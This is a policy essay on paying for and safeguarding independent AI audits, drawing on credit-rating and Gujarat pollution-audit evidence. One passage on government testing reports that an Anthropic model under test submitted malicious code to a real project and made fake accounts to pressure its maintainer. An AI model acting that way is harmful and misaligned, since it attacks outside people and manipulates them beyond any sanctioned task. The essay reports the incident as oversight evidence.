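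Some specialists sell AI cover, but they limit it to $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance. Insurers told Trout that a few companies might cover a leading developer for a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. Trout expects the market to fail much above $500 million, so a requirement to carry more cover than that would need a mutual insurer or a pool that the government pushed insurers to form. Without either, developers might have to stop work because they couldn't buy the required policy.

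CSIS blames the retreat mainly on a lack of information. Insurers can't see which models a client uses, how it manages them or whether its claimed safeguards exist. CSIS recommends that governments license independent verification organizations to find out. On this view, insurers are at least as much customers for verification as a substitute for it. Having insurers hire the verifiers would still be better than having developers pay them, because insurers would bear the losses from a careless check. If developers hired verifiers to get cheaper policies, the conflict of interest would remain.

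### One company for the standard, the test and the policy

AIUC itself writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, according to the cybersecurity executive Zeltser in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Outside auditors collect evidence and write the reports. The standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. AIUC launched publicly in 2025 with $15 million from investors who included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025).

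The company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor. Sensiba, an accounting firm that joined the scheme, lists five others, including BDO and Grant Thornton. The company also decides which of its agents to submit and, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "agent", what counts as one. It could get a simple customer service bot certified and leave its riskier products untested. A hurried buyer might then assume the certificate covered everything.

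Having one company run both the standard and the insurance has advantages. AIUC can use its tests to set premiums and its claims to improve the tests, and it retests certified agents every quarter. But it also earns more if more companies pass. Its founders reply that AIUC itself would lose money on certified agents that cause losses, which is Weil's argument on a smaller scale. This reply is convincing only when the client also buys insurance, and only for the losses AIUC would bear. If a company buys the certificate without the insurance, AIUC earns a fee and risks little more than its reputation.

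KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its AI products had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. A buyer would also need to know how hard the tests were and what counted as passing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that AIUC has since announced a joint product with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination of companies' security controls that the AICPA oversees, so part of the package has an outside supervisor. Desai's firm, Schellman, was the first to audit companies against AIUC-1, so it benefits if the standard succeeds.

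### Why buyers rarely pay for audits

A bank that lets an AI agent move money has good reason to want an audit, and it wouldn't worry about upsetting the developer. But a good audit helps every customer, including those who didn't pay for it. Suppose an audit of a popular model costs $1 million and would be worth $5,000 to each of 1,000 business customers. Together they would gain $5 million, but none would spend $1 million to gain $5,000, and each would rather wait for someone else to pay, which economists call free riding.

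Customers can avoid the problem by refusing to buy from a developer without an audit. The developer then pays and passes on the cost in its prices, but it usually picks the auditor too. Writing "independent" into the contract won't help much if nobody has defined the word. A White House accord of September 29, 2026, calls on AI companies to use outside auditors or evaluators. Desai objects that it sets no rules on who qualifies or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different checks.

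A very large customer, such as a government department, could afford to hire its own auditor. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, call this a second-party audit. The seller no longer pays the auditor, but the audit serves the customer's priorities. A police department buying software to predict crime might test whether it helped officers find suspects and pay less attention to how often it sent them after innocent people, who aren't customers and can't threaten to buy from someone else.

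### Auditors paid from a common fund

A common fund avoids free riding by collecting money from everyone who should contribute. Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay it. They would also create an oversight board that could discipline auditors, ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit, and require them to rotate between clients. They acknowledge that rotation has a drawback, because an auditor learns more about a complex company the longer it works there.

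Raji and colleagues compared audits in fields from children's toys to nursing homes. Of the ten third-party systems in their table, six let the audited company choose and pay a private auditor, and the other four used public inspectors. None had a regulator assign private auditors, so this arrangement has been tried less than either alternative. The best evidence for it comes from a randomized trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

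*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and that a nonprofit choose and pay the assessors. For companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, that comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million each, about what large American companies pay for financial audits.

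Under their plan, developers would pool the money themselves, beginning with an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A voluntary fund has its own free riders, because a developer that paid nothing could still benefit from greater public trust in AI. It also gives large contributors leverage. If one company supplied $50 million of a $150 million fund, it could threaten to withdraw a third of the budget over a harsh report. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. The fund's managers would still need a reason to choose good auditors, since they wouldn't pay for a disaster the auditors missed.

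### Testing by governments

A government tester can publish bad news without losing a fee. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with some safeguards switched off and with access to the internet. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. In October, the institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and reported that telling the model its target was a real person did not make it attack less often.

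The findings embarrassed both Anthropic and the institute, whose own test had let the model reach an outsider. A tester hoping for another contract from Anthropic would have had a strong reason to keep the findings private. But Anthropic had already disclosed four similar incidents from other tests, so the institute's independence may not be the only reason the public heard about this incident.

Public testers can also miss important problems, even when no vendor pays them to overlook anything. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face recognition software for years without measuring how results differed by demographic group. According to Raji and colleagues, this changed only after outside researchers published their own audit. It then emerged that the software could be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white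 men.

Governments often lack staff for this work, and their priorities can change after an election. A 2022 bill in Congress would have added 75 posts at the FTC to help oversee automated decisions. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The Trump administration later used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, according to CSIS. A tester inside such a government could face pressure to be harsh on a company that is out of favor, or lenient with one that officials see as important to competition with China.

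The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) may gain a larger role, but the proposals differ on what it would do. Fathom reports that Anthropic and a draft bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have CAISI decide what safety results developers must achieve. OpenAI would have it set only the methods for audits. OpenAI's version would give the public more comparable tests but leave open how much danger is acceptable.

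### Donors, and permission to test

Donations can also fund evaluators, but Koivula and Tlaie call this money unpredictable and too limited to support enough testing. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of leading developers, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. That target is $6.5 million a year, less than a single developer would pay into Koivula and Tlaie's fund.

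Donors can have interests of their own. AVERI has accepted money from current and former employees of leading AI companies, some of whom may own shares in the businesses it wants audited. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds the same funders and board members at many supposedly independent evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, for example, co-founded AIUC (Schellman, 2026) and sits on the board of METR, which tests advanced models. This overlap need not bias METR's work, but banning evaluators from taking developers' money would not prevent it.

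Some evaluators have proposed rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The evaluators would keep full editorial control. They could not belong to a developer, do other significant business with one or accept payment that depended on their findings, but a developer could still pay them a fixed fee.

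Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the Forum's detailed standard overlooks pending job offers and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard can't prevent a developer from using future access to pressure an evaluator. An evaluator that takes no money from the developer still needs permission to test its next model. After a harsh report, the developer could deny that permission or grant it only a few days before launch. The evaluator's staff, reputation and donations all depend on access to the newest systems, so losing it could hurt the evaluator as much as losing a client would hurt an auditor.

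People who test a company's systems without permission can face legal threats. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising system, and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch. A legal right to test would protect such work and make it safer for invited evaluators to publish bad results. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to give information to the licensed verifiers they hire. Public institutes and donor-funded evaluators, whom developers don't pay, arguably need that right more.

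## Does reputation keep a paid certifier honest? Evidence from credit ratings

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Borrowers choose and pay the three largest agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, much as developers would choose and pay licensed AI verifiers. The agencies have long argued that their reputations keep them honest, because investors would ignore an agency that inflated its clients' grades, and borrowers would then stop paying for them. Researchers can test this argument on credit ratings in ways that are not yet possible for AI, because the arrangement is half a century old and bonds either pay or default.

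### Why borrowers began to pay

For roughly their first sixty years, rating agencies sold their grades to investors. John Moody published the first letter grades for railroad bonds in a book in 1909. The grades had no legal force and were based mostly on public information. Yet Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023), in *The Value of Ratings*, found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its price implied, the bond's yield rose. Investors demanded a higher return for holding it, so they evidently valued an outsider's judgment.

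Credit rating agencies found it harder to sell ratings to investors as copying became easier. Bush, in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, describes how investors could photocopy ratings that others had bought, or infer them from market prices. The same free riding discourages AI customers from paying for audits. The agencies also needed more money to cover a growing market, and they wanted confidential information that only the borrower could supply.

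Moody's began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds, in 1970. S&P did the same for corporate bonds in July 1974. Under this arrangement, known as issuer-pays, anyone can read a published rating for free, and the issuer recovers the fee by borrowing more cheaply. By 2011, issuer-pays accounted for 99% of the outstanding ratings from agencies recognized by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

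That recognition dates from 1975, when the SEC began using approved agencies' ratings to set how much capital brokers had to hold. Moody's, S&P and Fitch were the first three agencies approved. From then on, some investors needed a high rating from an approved agency whether or not they believed it.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

In the early 2000s, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbed the first losses. Suppose the top tranche made up 80% of a pool. If 40% of the borrowers defaulted and selling their homes recovered half of each loan, the pool would lose 20% of its value and the top tranche would still pay in full. A pool of risky loans could therefore produce a large amount of apparently safe debt, unless too many borrowers defaulted at once.

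Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011). Only six private-sector American companies held that grade in early 2010. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006, 83% were later downgraded.

The agencies had rules that were supposed to prevent this. Committees decided ratings, fees followed fixed schedules, and analysts faced limits on what they could invest in. In 2003, the SEC accepted in a report that such rules kept issuers from having much influence. Five years later, SEC examiners found that some agencies had let people who worked on ratings join fee discussions, against the agencies' own policies. Bush dates the decline in rating quality to between early 2005 and mid-2007, when the market was at its peak.

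The conflict of interest doesn't explain everything, because many banks, investors and regulators with no rating fees at stake also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country. To separate greed from error, economists have had to work out when inflating a rating would be profitable and then look for cases in which only the incentives changed.

### When inflating a rating pays

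Suppose a generous rating earns an agency an extra fee, f, because the client would otherwise go elsewhere. There is a probability p that investors discover the inflation, and discovery would cost the agency future business worth V. An agency that cares only about profit inflates the rating when

f > pV

Suppose an agency earns an extra fee of 1 by inflating a rating, but loses future business worth 20 if it is exposed. Inflating is profitable if the chance of exposure is below 5%, the point at which the expected loss equals the fee. At 10%, the expected loss is 2, so the agency does better by being honest. At 2%, the expected loss is only 0.4, so even a reputation worth twenty times the fee would not keep the agency honest.

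Delay makes the problem worse. If exposure would come after ten years and the agency discounts future income by 10% a year, losing business worth 20 then costs it 7.7 in today's terms. Even a 10% chance of exposure has an expected cost of just 0.77, less than the fee.

Another weakness of mortgage ratings was that they were likely to fail together. Suppose an agency whose reputation is worth 20 inflates ten ratings for a total of 10 in extra fees, and only a national housing crash, with a 10% probability, would reveal that any of them were wrong. The agency can lose its reputation only once, so its expected loss is 2, the same as if it had inflated one rating.

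How much future business a certifier risks also depends on whether its clients can go elsewhere. All three big rating agencies made similar mistakes before 2008, and an issuer that wanted a widely accepted rating still had to hire one of them. The scandal badly damaged their reputations, but they lost little market share. They still issued 95.1% of outstanding bond ratings worldwide in 2019, according to Bush, and Moody's profit margin had reached 49% in 2017.

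Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) formalized the argument in *Rating the raters*. In their model, reputation disciplines an agency only if enough of its income comes from work other than rating complex products. An agency with a large ordinary bond business would risk all of it by inflating a few mortgage ratings. Once complex products supply most of its income, the agency can do better by building up trust and then exploiting it. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) predicts more ratings inflation when investors are trusting or agencies expect little damage to their reputations, both of which are typical of a boom. Defaults are rare in good years, so few people have reason to examine a rating that looks too high.

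### How shopping inflates honest ratings

Published ratings can be too high even if every agency reports exactly what it believes, because an issuer can collect several ratings and publish only the most favorable. This practice is called ratings shopping. If each rating equals the bond's true quality plus an independent error drawn from the same normal distribution with mean zero, the highest of several ratings is too high on average, even though each rating is unbiased. With two ratings, the higher one exceeds the true quality by an average of 1/√π, or about 0.56, standard deviations of the error.

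The table converts this bias into notches. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from BBB to BBB+. The third column is for a simple bond, where the agencies' errors have a standard deviation of half a notch, and the fourth is for a complex security, where the standard deviation is two notches.

| Ratings collected | Average bias of the best one, in standard deviations | Simple bond | Complex security |
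|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.3 notches | 1.1 notches |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.4 notches | 1.7 notches |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.6 notches | 2.3 notches |

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* why the problem would grow with products such as mortgage securities. When an asset is simple, honest agencies nearly agree, so the issuer gains little by seeking several ratings. As assets become more complex, the ratings differ more and the highest one overstates the asset's quality by more, even if every agency stays as honest as before.

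If issuers had to publish every rating they obtained, investors could take the average, which would be unbiased. If investors knew only how many ratings an issuer had obtained, they could still subtract the bias expected from publishing only the best one. A developer that runs many safety tests and publishes only its best score creates the same bias, and its customers can't correct for it because they don't know how many scores it left out.

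Some investors do correct for ratings shopping. Mandel (2020) defends the issuer-pays model in *Credit Rating Agencies*, published by the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Mandel points out that most bond buyers want ratings from more than one agency. Among mortgage securities below triple-A, tranches with a single rating lost much more than those with several. Research that Mandel cites also found that buyers demanded higher yields on bonds with inflated ratings. But a regulation that uses the rating as issued does not correct for shopping.

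### What happened when the payer changed

In mid-1974, S&P switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging bond issuers, as Moody's already did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the grades that the two agencies gave to the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's grades were lower than Moody's before the switch, then rose until the difference disappeared. A general change in the economy is unlikely to explain the rise, because it should have affected both agencies.

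The increase averaged about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. It reduced borrowing costs by about 0.1 percentage points, a saving Jiang and colleagues put at $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its grades only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. That pattern is hard to explain except as a response to the conflict of interest. But the study compared S&P's grades with Moody's, not with later defaults, so it doesn't show whether S&P had previously been too strict. The effect was also far too small to turn a risky mortgage pool into triple-A debt.

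Competition between issuer-paid agencies seems to have made ratings worse. Fitch was a minor competitor in the 1990s but issued about a third of US corporate ratings by 2007, and it grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used those differences to study how S&P and Moody's responded. Where Fitch's market share grew more, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting bond yields and defaults. Fitch's growth gave issuers more choice of agency and left each agency with less future business to protect.

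A competitor paid by investors had the opposite effect. Egan-Jones, a small agency founded in 1995, originally sold its ratings mainly to investors. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of companies became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones began to cover those companies. Egan-Jones couldn't take S&P's clients by offering them better grades, but it could make S&P's mistakes easier to see. Supporters of licensed AI verifiers rely heavily on competition, and these two studies suggest that competition helps only if the competitors are trying to please the people who use the results.

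Long client relationships and shareholders' investments can also bias an agency's ratings, and a ban on result-dependent fees would have prevented neither problem. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's was more generous than S&P to companies in which these two shareholders had large investments.

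### The case for letting issuers pay

The best argument for issuer-pays is that it gives agencies better information. Companies show budgets, forecasts and loan agreements to the agencies they hire, and let analysts visit their sites and question executives. S&P and Moody's began downgrading the Italian food company Parmalat in November 2002, about a year before it admitted hiding billions of euros of debt. In mid-2003, most stock analysts were still recommending that investors buy or hold its shares.

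Accounting researchers Huang and Wang tested whether this was typical by studying 177 accounting frauds between 1999 and 2018 at companies that both S&P and Egan-Jones had rated. On average, S&P took its first negative action 83 to 121 days before Egan-Jones did. Adding S&P's actions to a standard fraud model raised the share of companies it classified correctly by 2.5%, compared with 1% for Egan-Jones. These are small improvements to a model that was right only 54% of the time, but they are evidence against the claim that an agency paid by the company it rates won't report bad news.

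S&P and Egan-Jones differed in the information they had access to as well as in who paid them, so we can't conclude from comparing them that the issuer-pays model itself is harmless. Huang and Wang suggest requiring companies to disclose some confidential information to every rating agency under controlled conditions.

Mandel also defends the agencies' record on mortgage securities. Among those that S&P and Moody's rated in 2006, securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over the next ten years, so the ratings still contained useful information about relative risk. But investors expect triple-A debt to be safe, and a correct ranking doesn't guarantee that. If 20% of triple-A securities and 60% of BBB ones defaulted, the ratings would rank the two groups correctly, but the triple-A grade would still badly understate the risk.

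The investor-pays model has its own conflicts of interest. An investor about to buy a bond may prefer a low rating, which makes the bond cheaper, but one that already owns it may prefer a high rating. Capital rules give investors another reason to want high ratings, because they require less capital to be set aside for highly rated bonds. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Such upgrades would let its customers hold these riskier bonds with less capital.

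Several critics would still have the issuer pay for its rating but not let it choose the agency. Mathis and colleagues proposed a "platform-pays" model, in which a central platform would stand between the issuer and the agency. Mandel objects that an agency assigned work at random has little reason to do it well, and that a government would have to decide which agencies qualified. The levy proposed for AI verification would face both problems, unless the body assigning the work also rewarded accuracy.

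### Reform after 2008

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 strengthened the SEC's supervision of rating agencies and made them easier to sue. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims by the US government and several states over its mortgage ratings, and Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in 2017. Neither case ended in a finding of fraud. Huang and Wang found that S&P became better at detecting fraud after 2008 while Egan-Jones did not, and they attribute the difference to S&P's greater legal exposure. The crisis could also have made S&P more careful, but the result is consistent with liability helping.

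The reforms left the issuer-pays system in place. An amendment by Senator Al Franken would have had a board assign an agency to give each structured product its first rating. Congress passed a weaker version that told the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never put the system in place. The EU also kept issuer-pays, but it required two ratings for structured products and made issuers change agencies periodically for some of those products. It also limited investors' stakes in competing agencies.

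Since 2007, a US rule has barred SEC-registered rating agencies from issuing a rating requested by a client that supplied 10% or more of their revenue in the previous year. The SEC reasoned that an agency could hardly stay impartial if losing one client would hurt it so much. In late 2025, Egan-Jones asked for an exemption because an insurance company had ordered so many extra ratings that its share of the agency's revenue was about to cross the limit. The SEC (2026) refused in March. In 2022, it had found that Egan-Jones willfully broke the same rule, and the company settled that case without admitting or denying the findings.

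### The dispute over private ratings

That insurer wanted so many ratings because American capital rules depend on them. An insurer holding a $100 million bond rated BBB has to set aside about $1.5 million, less than half what it would need for a bond rated BB or BB+, according to the Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026). Much of this business now involves private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks. It also involves ratings that only the client and selected investors can see. The investor often pays for these ratings, but it still wants a high grade because that reduces the capital its regulator requires.

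The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates American state insurance regulators, compared private ratings from 2023 with its own assessments and found the private ratings 2.74 notches higher on average. The gap was 3 notches for smaller agencies and 1.9 for larger ones. Of 109 securities that moved from an NAIC grade to a private rating that year, 80% received a higher grade and 4% a lower one. These figures appear in Financial Times articles that Scope Ratings (2026), a European agency, submitted to the EU's financial markets regulator.

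This looks like ratings shopping, but it doesn't show how inflated private ratings are in general, because insurers are most likely to seek a second opinion when they think the first was too harsh. In May 2025, Fitch used the NAIC's report to criticize smaller competitors. One of them, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), called the research "statistically unsound", and the NAIC took the report off its website for further editing. Fitch and KBRA competed for the same business, so each had a commercial reason for its position.

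In *Rating Without Market Discipline*, Li, Oh and Ricciardi (2026) of Columbia Business School studied private ratings of bonds held by American life insurers. According to Institutional Investor, insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion to $481 billion, or from 1.5% to 12% of their bonds. Insurers had to write down the value of privately rated bonds more often than that of publicly rated ones with the same regulatory grade, yet agencies downgraded the privately rated bonds less often.

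Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), who work for KBRA, reply that a write-down is an accounting decision, not a default, and that the main dataset doesn't identify which agency rated each bond. They also calculate that the study's estimate of about $4 billion in missing capital is only 0.5% of what the industry holds. KBRA earns money from private ratings, but these are fair objections. A Chicago Fed working paper, *Market Knows Best* (2026), estimated that privately rated bonds carried extra risk worth three notches, but attributed a substantial part of this to the difficulty of selling them quickly. The ratings seem too generous, though the extra risk of default is probably well below three notches.

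Egan-Jones has attracted the most criticism. Stenlund (2026) reports in *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* that about 25 analysts issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025, or about one every two working days for each analyst. Egan-Jones says its analysts have more than 13 days on average for each new deal, which is possible if they work on several at once. It also says that its public ratings are within 0.19 notches of another major agency's on average, and that its private ratings have had far fewer defaults than expected. The comparison of public ratings is weak evidence about the private ones, which outsiders can't check.

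Reputation has had some effect on Egan-Jones. BlackRock and Blue Owl, two large investment companies, reject its ratings in some of their fund documents, and Bermuda's regulator removed it from an approved list in January 2026. In August, the SEC turned down its application to rate two more classes of debt, although Egan-Jones (2026) pointed out that its existing registrations were unaffected. But a good reputation doesn't guarantee accuracy. KBRA, which several investors regard as more reliable, gave a triple-A rating to the safest tranche of debt from the car lender Tricolor a few months before Tricolor went bankrupt amid allegations of fraud. Egan-Jones did not rate Tricolor.

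### How well the comparison fits AI

AI verifiers would depend on their clients even more than rating agencies do. There are so few leading developers that each might supply half of its verifier's income. A verifier would need at least 11 clients paying equal amounts to stay below the SEC's 10% limit on income from any one client. A large accounting firm could meet the limit because AI would be a small part of its business, and Mathis and colleagues' model suggests that such a firm would have more reason to protect its reputation. A regulator that adopted the limit would probably face pressure to relax it for new firms, as the SEC temporarily did for KBRA and Morningstar when they were entering a market with few issuers.

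Corporate bonds default often enough for a rating agency's mistakes to show up in the statistics, but AI disasters are far rarer. A careful verifier with two clients, each with a 1% chance of a disaster every year, would have an 82% chance of a clean record after ten years. A lenient verifier with two clients, each with a 2% chance, would still have a 67% chance. Smaller incidents, such as the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, could help tell the two verifiers apart sooner, but only if developers reported all of them.

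The comparison is weaker on the role of law, at least for now. Few rules treat an AI safety certificate as proof of anything, so customers can still ignore a verifier they distrust, as investors could ignore Moody's in 1909. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, a report from any licensed verifier would meet the largest developers' legal duty. Insurance regulation shows the danger. Under the NAIC's rules, a triple-A rating counts the same whichever approved agency gave it, so a lenient agency is as useful to an insurer as a strict one, and often more useful.

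Rating agencies have long tried to avoid legal responsibility by describing their ratings as opinions. KBRA's disclaimer still calls them opinions and denies all liability for losses from their use. Congress has reduced this protection since the financial crisis, but the FRONTIER Act would give AI verifiers almost complete immunity for catastrophic harm. Verifiers would then start out under even less legal pressure than rating agencies faced before 2008.

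AI verifiers also have no long record of losses to compare with their judgments. Rating agencies file performance statistics with the SEC every year, which is how Mandel could check ratings from 2006 against defaults a decade later. Publicly traded bonds have prices, so investors can see when the market disagrees with a rating. Private ratings lack most of this scrutiny, and they more closely resemble AI audits that developers commission under confidential contracts. In the case of Egan-Jones, the SEC warned that less transparency could increase the risk of undue influence.

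An AI verifier's mistakes could be found sooner than a rating agency's. A rating on a ten-year bond may take ten years to prove wrong, but a second tester with access to the same version of a model could repeat an assessment within weeks. The repeat assessments that the FRONTIER Act allows could therefore expose a lenient verifier long before any disaster.

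## Do auditors report differently when the audited firm does not choose them?

In 2009 and 2010, economists working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat took away some factories' power to choose and pay their auditors, and had technicians repeat a sample of the auditors' measurements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that auditors became about 80% less likely to record illegal pollution as legal, and that the factories then polluted less. Because factories were randomly assigned to the new system, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the studies of credit ratings.

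### The old system in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each year, a plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The scheme's safeguards were much like those proposed for licensed AI verifiers. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors that filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

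Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but taking and analyzing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, which suggests that many auditors weren't doing the work. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use, so its reviews were mostly a formality.

Repeat measurements showed that the auditors' reports were unreliable. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Independent technicians found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. They also found more plants with very low pollution than the auditors had reported, perhaps because it was cheaper for auditors to invent a figure just under the limit than to take a measurement.

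### The trial and its results

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

1. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The colleges did not audit plants in this category, so they weren't competing for the work.
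4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the technicians'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, technicians repeated readings at plants under both systems. The table, calculated from the study's estimates, shows the share of readings within the legal limit.

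| | According to the auditor | According to the technicians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hires and pays the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. In each year, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed no audit, which could have distorted the comparison. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for differences between the plants that filed and those that didn't, the improvement shrank only from 23 points to 19.

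Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant in the new system than at a plant that had hired it, so replacing bad auditors with good ones doesn't explain the improvement. This suggests that licensing competent AI verifiers may not be enough to ensure accurate reports.

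About six months after the last audits, a survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the overall effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the old system influenced it heavily, and capping the top 1% of readings cut the estimate to 0.11.

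The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the cleanup happened almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants seem to have changed their behavior in response to honest reports only when they expected serious punishment.

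### Which part of the new system worked?

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed, or whether random assignment alone or a central pool alone would make auditors honest. The sample of 473 plants was too small to give useful estimates for each change separately.

Accuracy bonuses probably made auditors more truthful. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, and real pollution is unlikely to have risen suddenly at only these plants. But the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

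Weaker evidence suggests that repeat measurements also helped. When technicians unexpectedly began checking plants in the old system, auditors whose work in that system had recently been checked became more accurate.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor caught understating a plant's pollution might still attract clients who wanted the same. If nobody repeated the measurements, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings, or take a bribe. And if the fee were below the cost of the work, even an honest auditor would struggle to do it properly.

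The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objects that the result was obvious and that the old system was a "disingenuous" baseline, since some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random to small public works such as school buildings. This criticism of the trial's novelty is fair, but it applies less to the trial's relevance to AI, where developers usually still choose and pay their auditors. The blogger also accepts that the trial helped overcome resistance to reform inside the regulator.

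Gujarat began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* from J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new rules also require checks on auditors' accuracy. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that the regulator adopted a predetermined fee.

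India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But they leave payment to any guidelines the central government may issue, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). If those guidelines let plants pay their auditors directly, the national scheme will lack part of the reform tested in Gujarat.

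Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300. They followed the plants for only two years, and warn that the technicians might eventually start colluding with auditors.

### Car owners who can choose their tester

New York State fixes the price of a car emissions test but lets the owner choose the tester. Most owners must take their cars to a licensed private station, where the test costs about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Stations can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Most stations also do repairs, so a loyal customer may be worth thousands of dollars a year.

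In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to that station the next year. After accounting for the car's model, age, mileage and area, each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. About 700 in 10,000 cars would normally fail, and one more nearby station meant that about 9 of those passed.

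Competition is the most likely explanation. Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities, couldn't lose customers to rivals, and they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. New stations, which had to win customers from established ones, responded to rivals especially strongly. Still, Bennett and colleagues warn that they can't prove competition caused the higher pass rates, because stations don't choose their locations at random.

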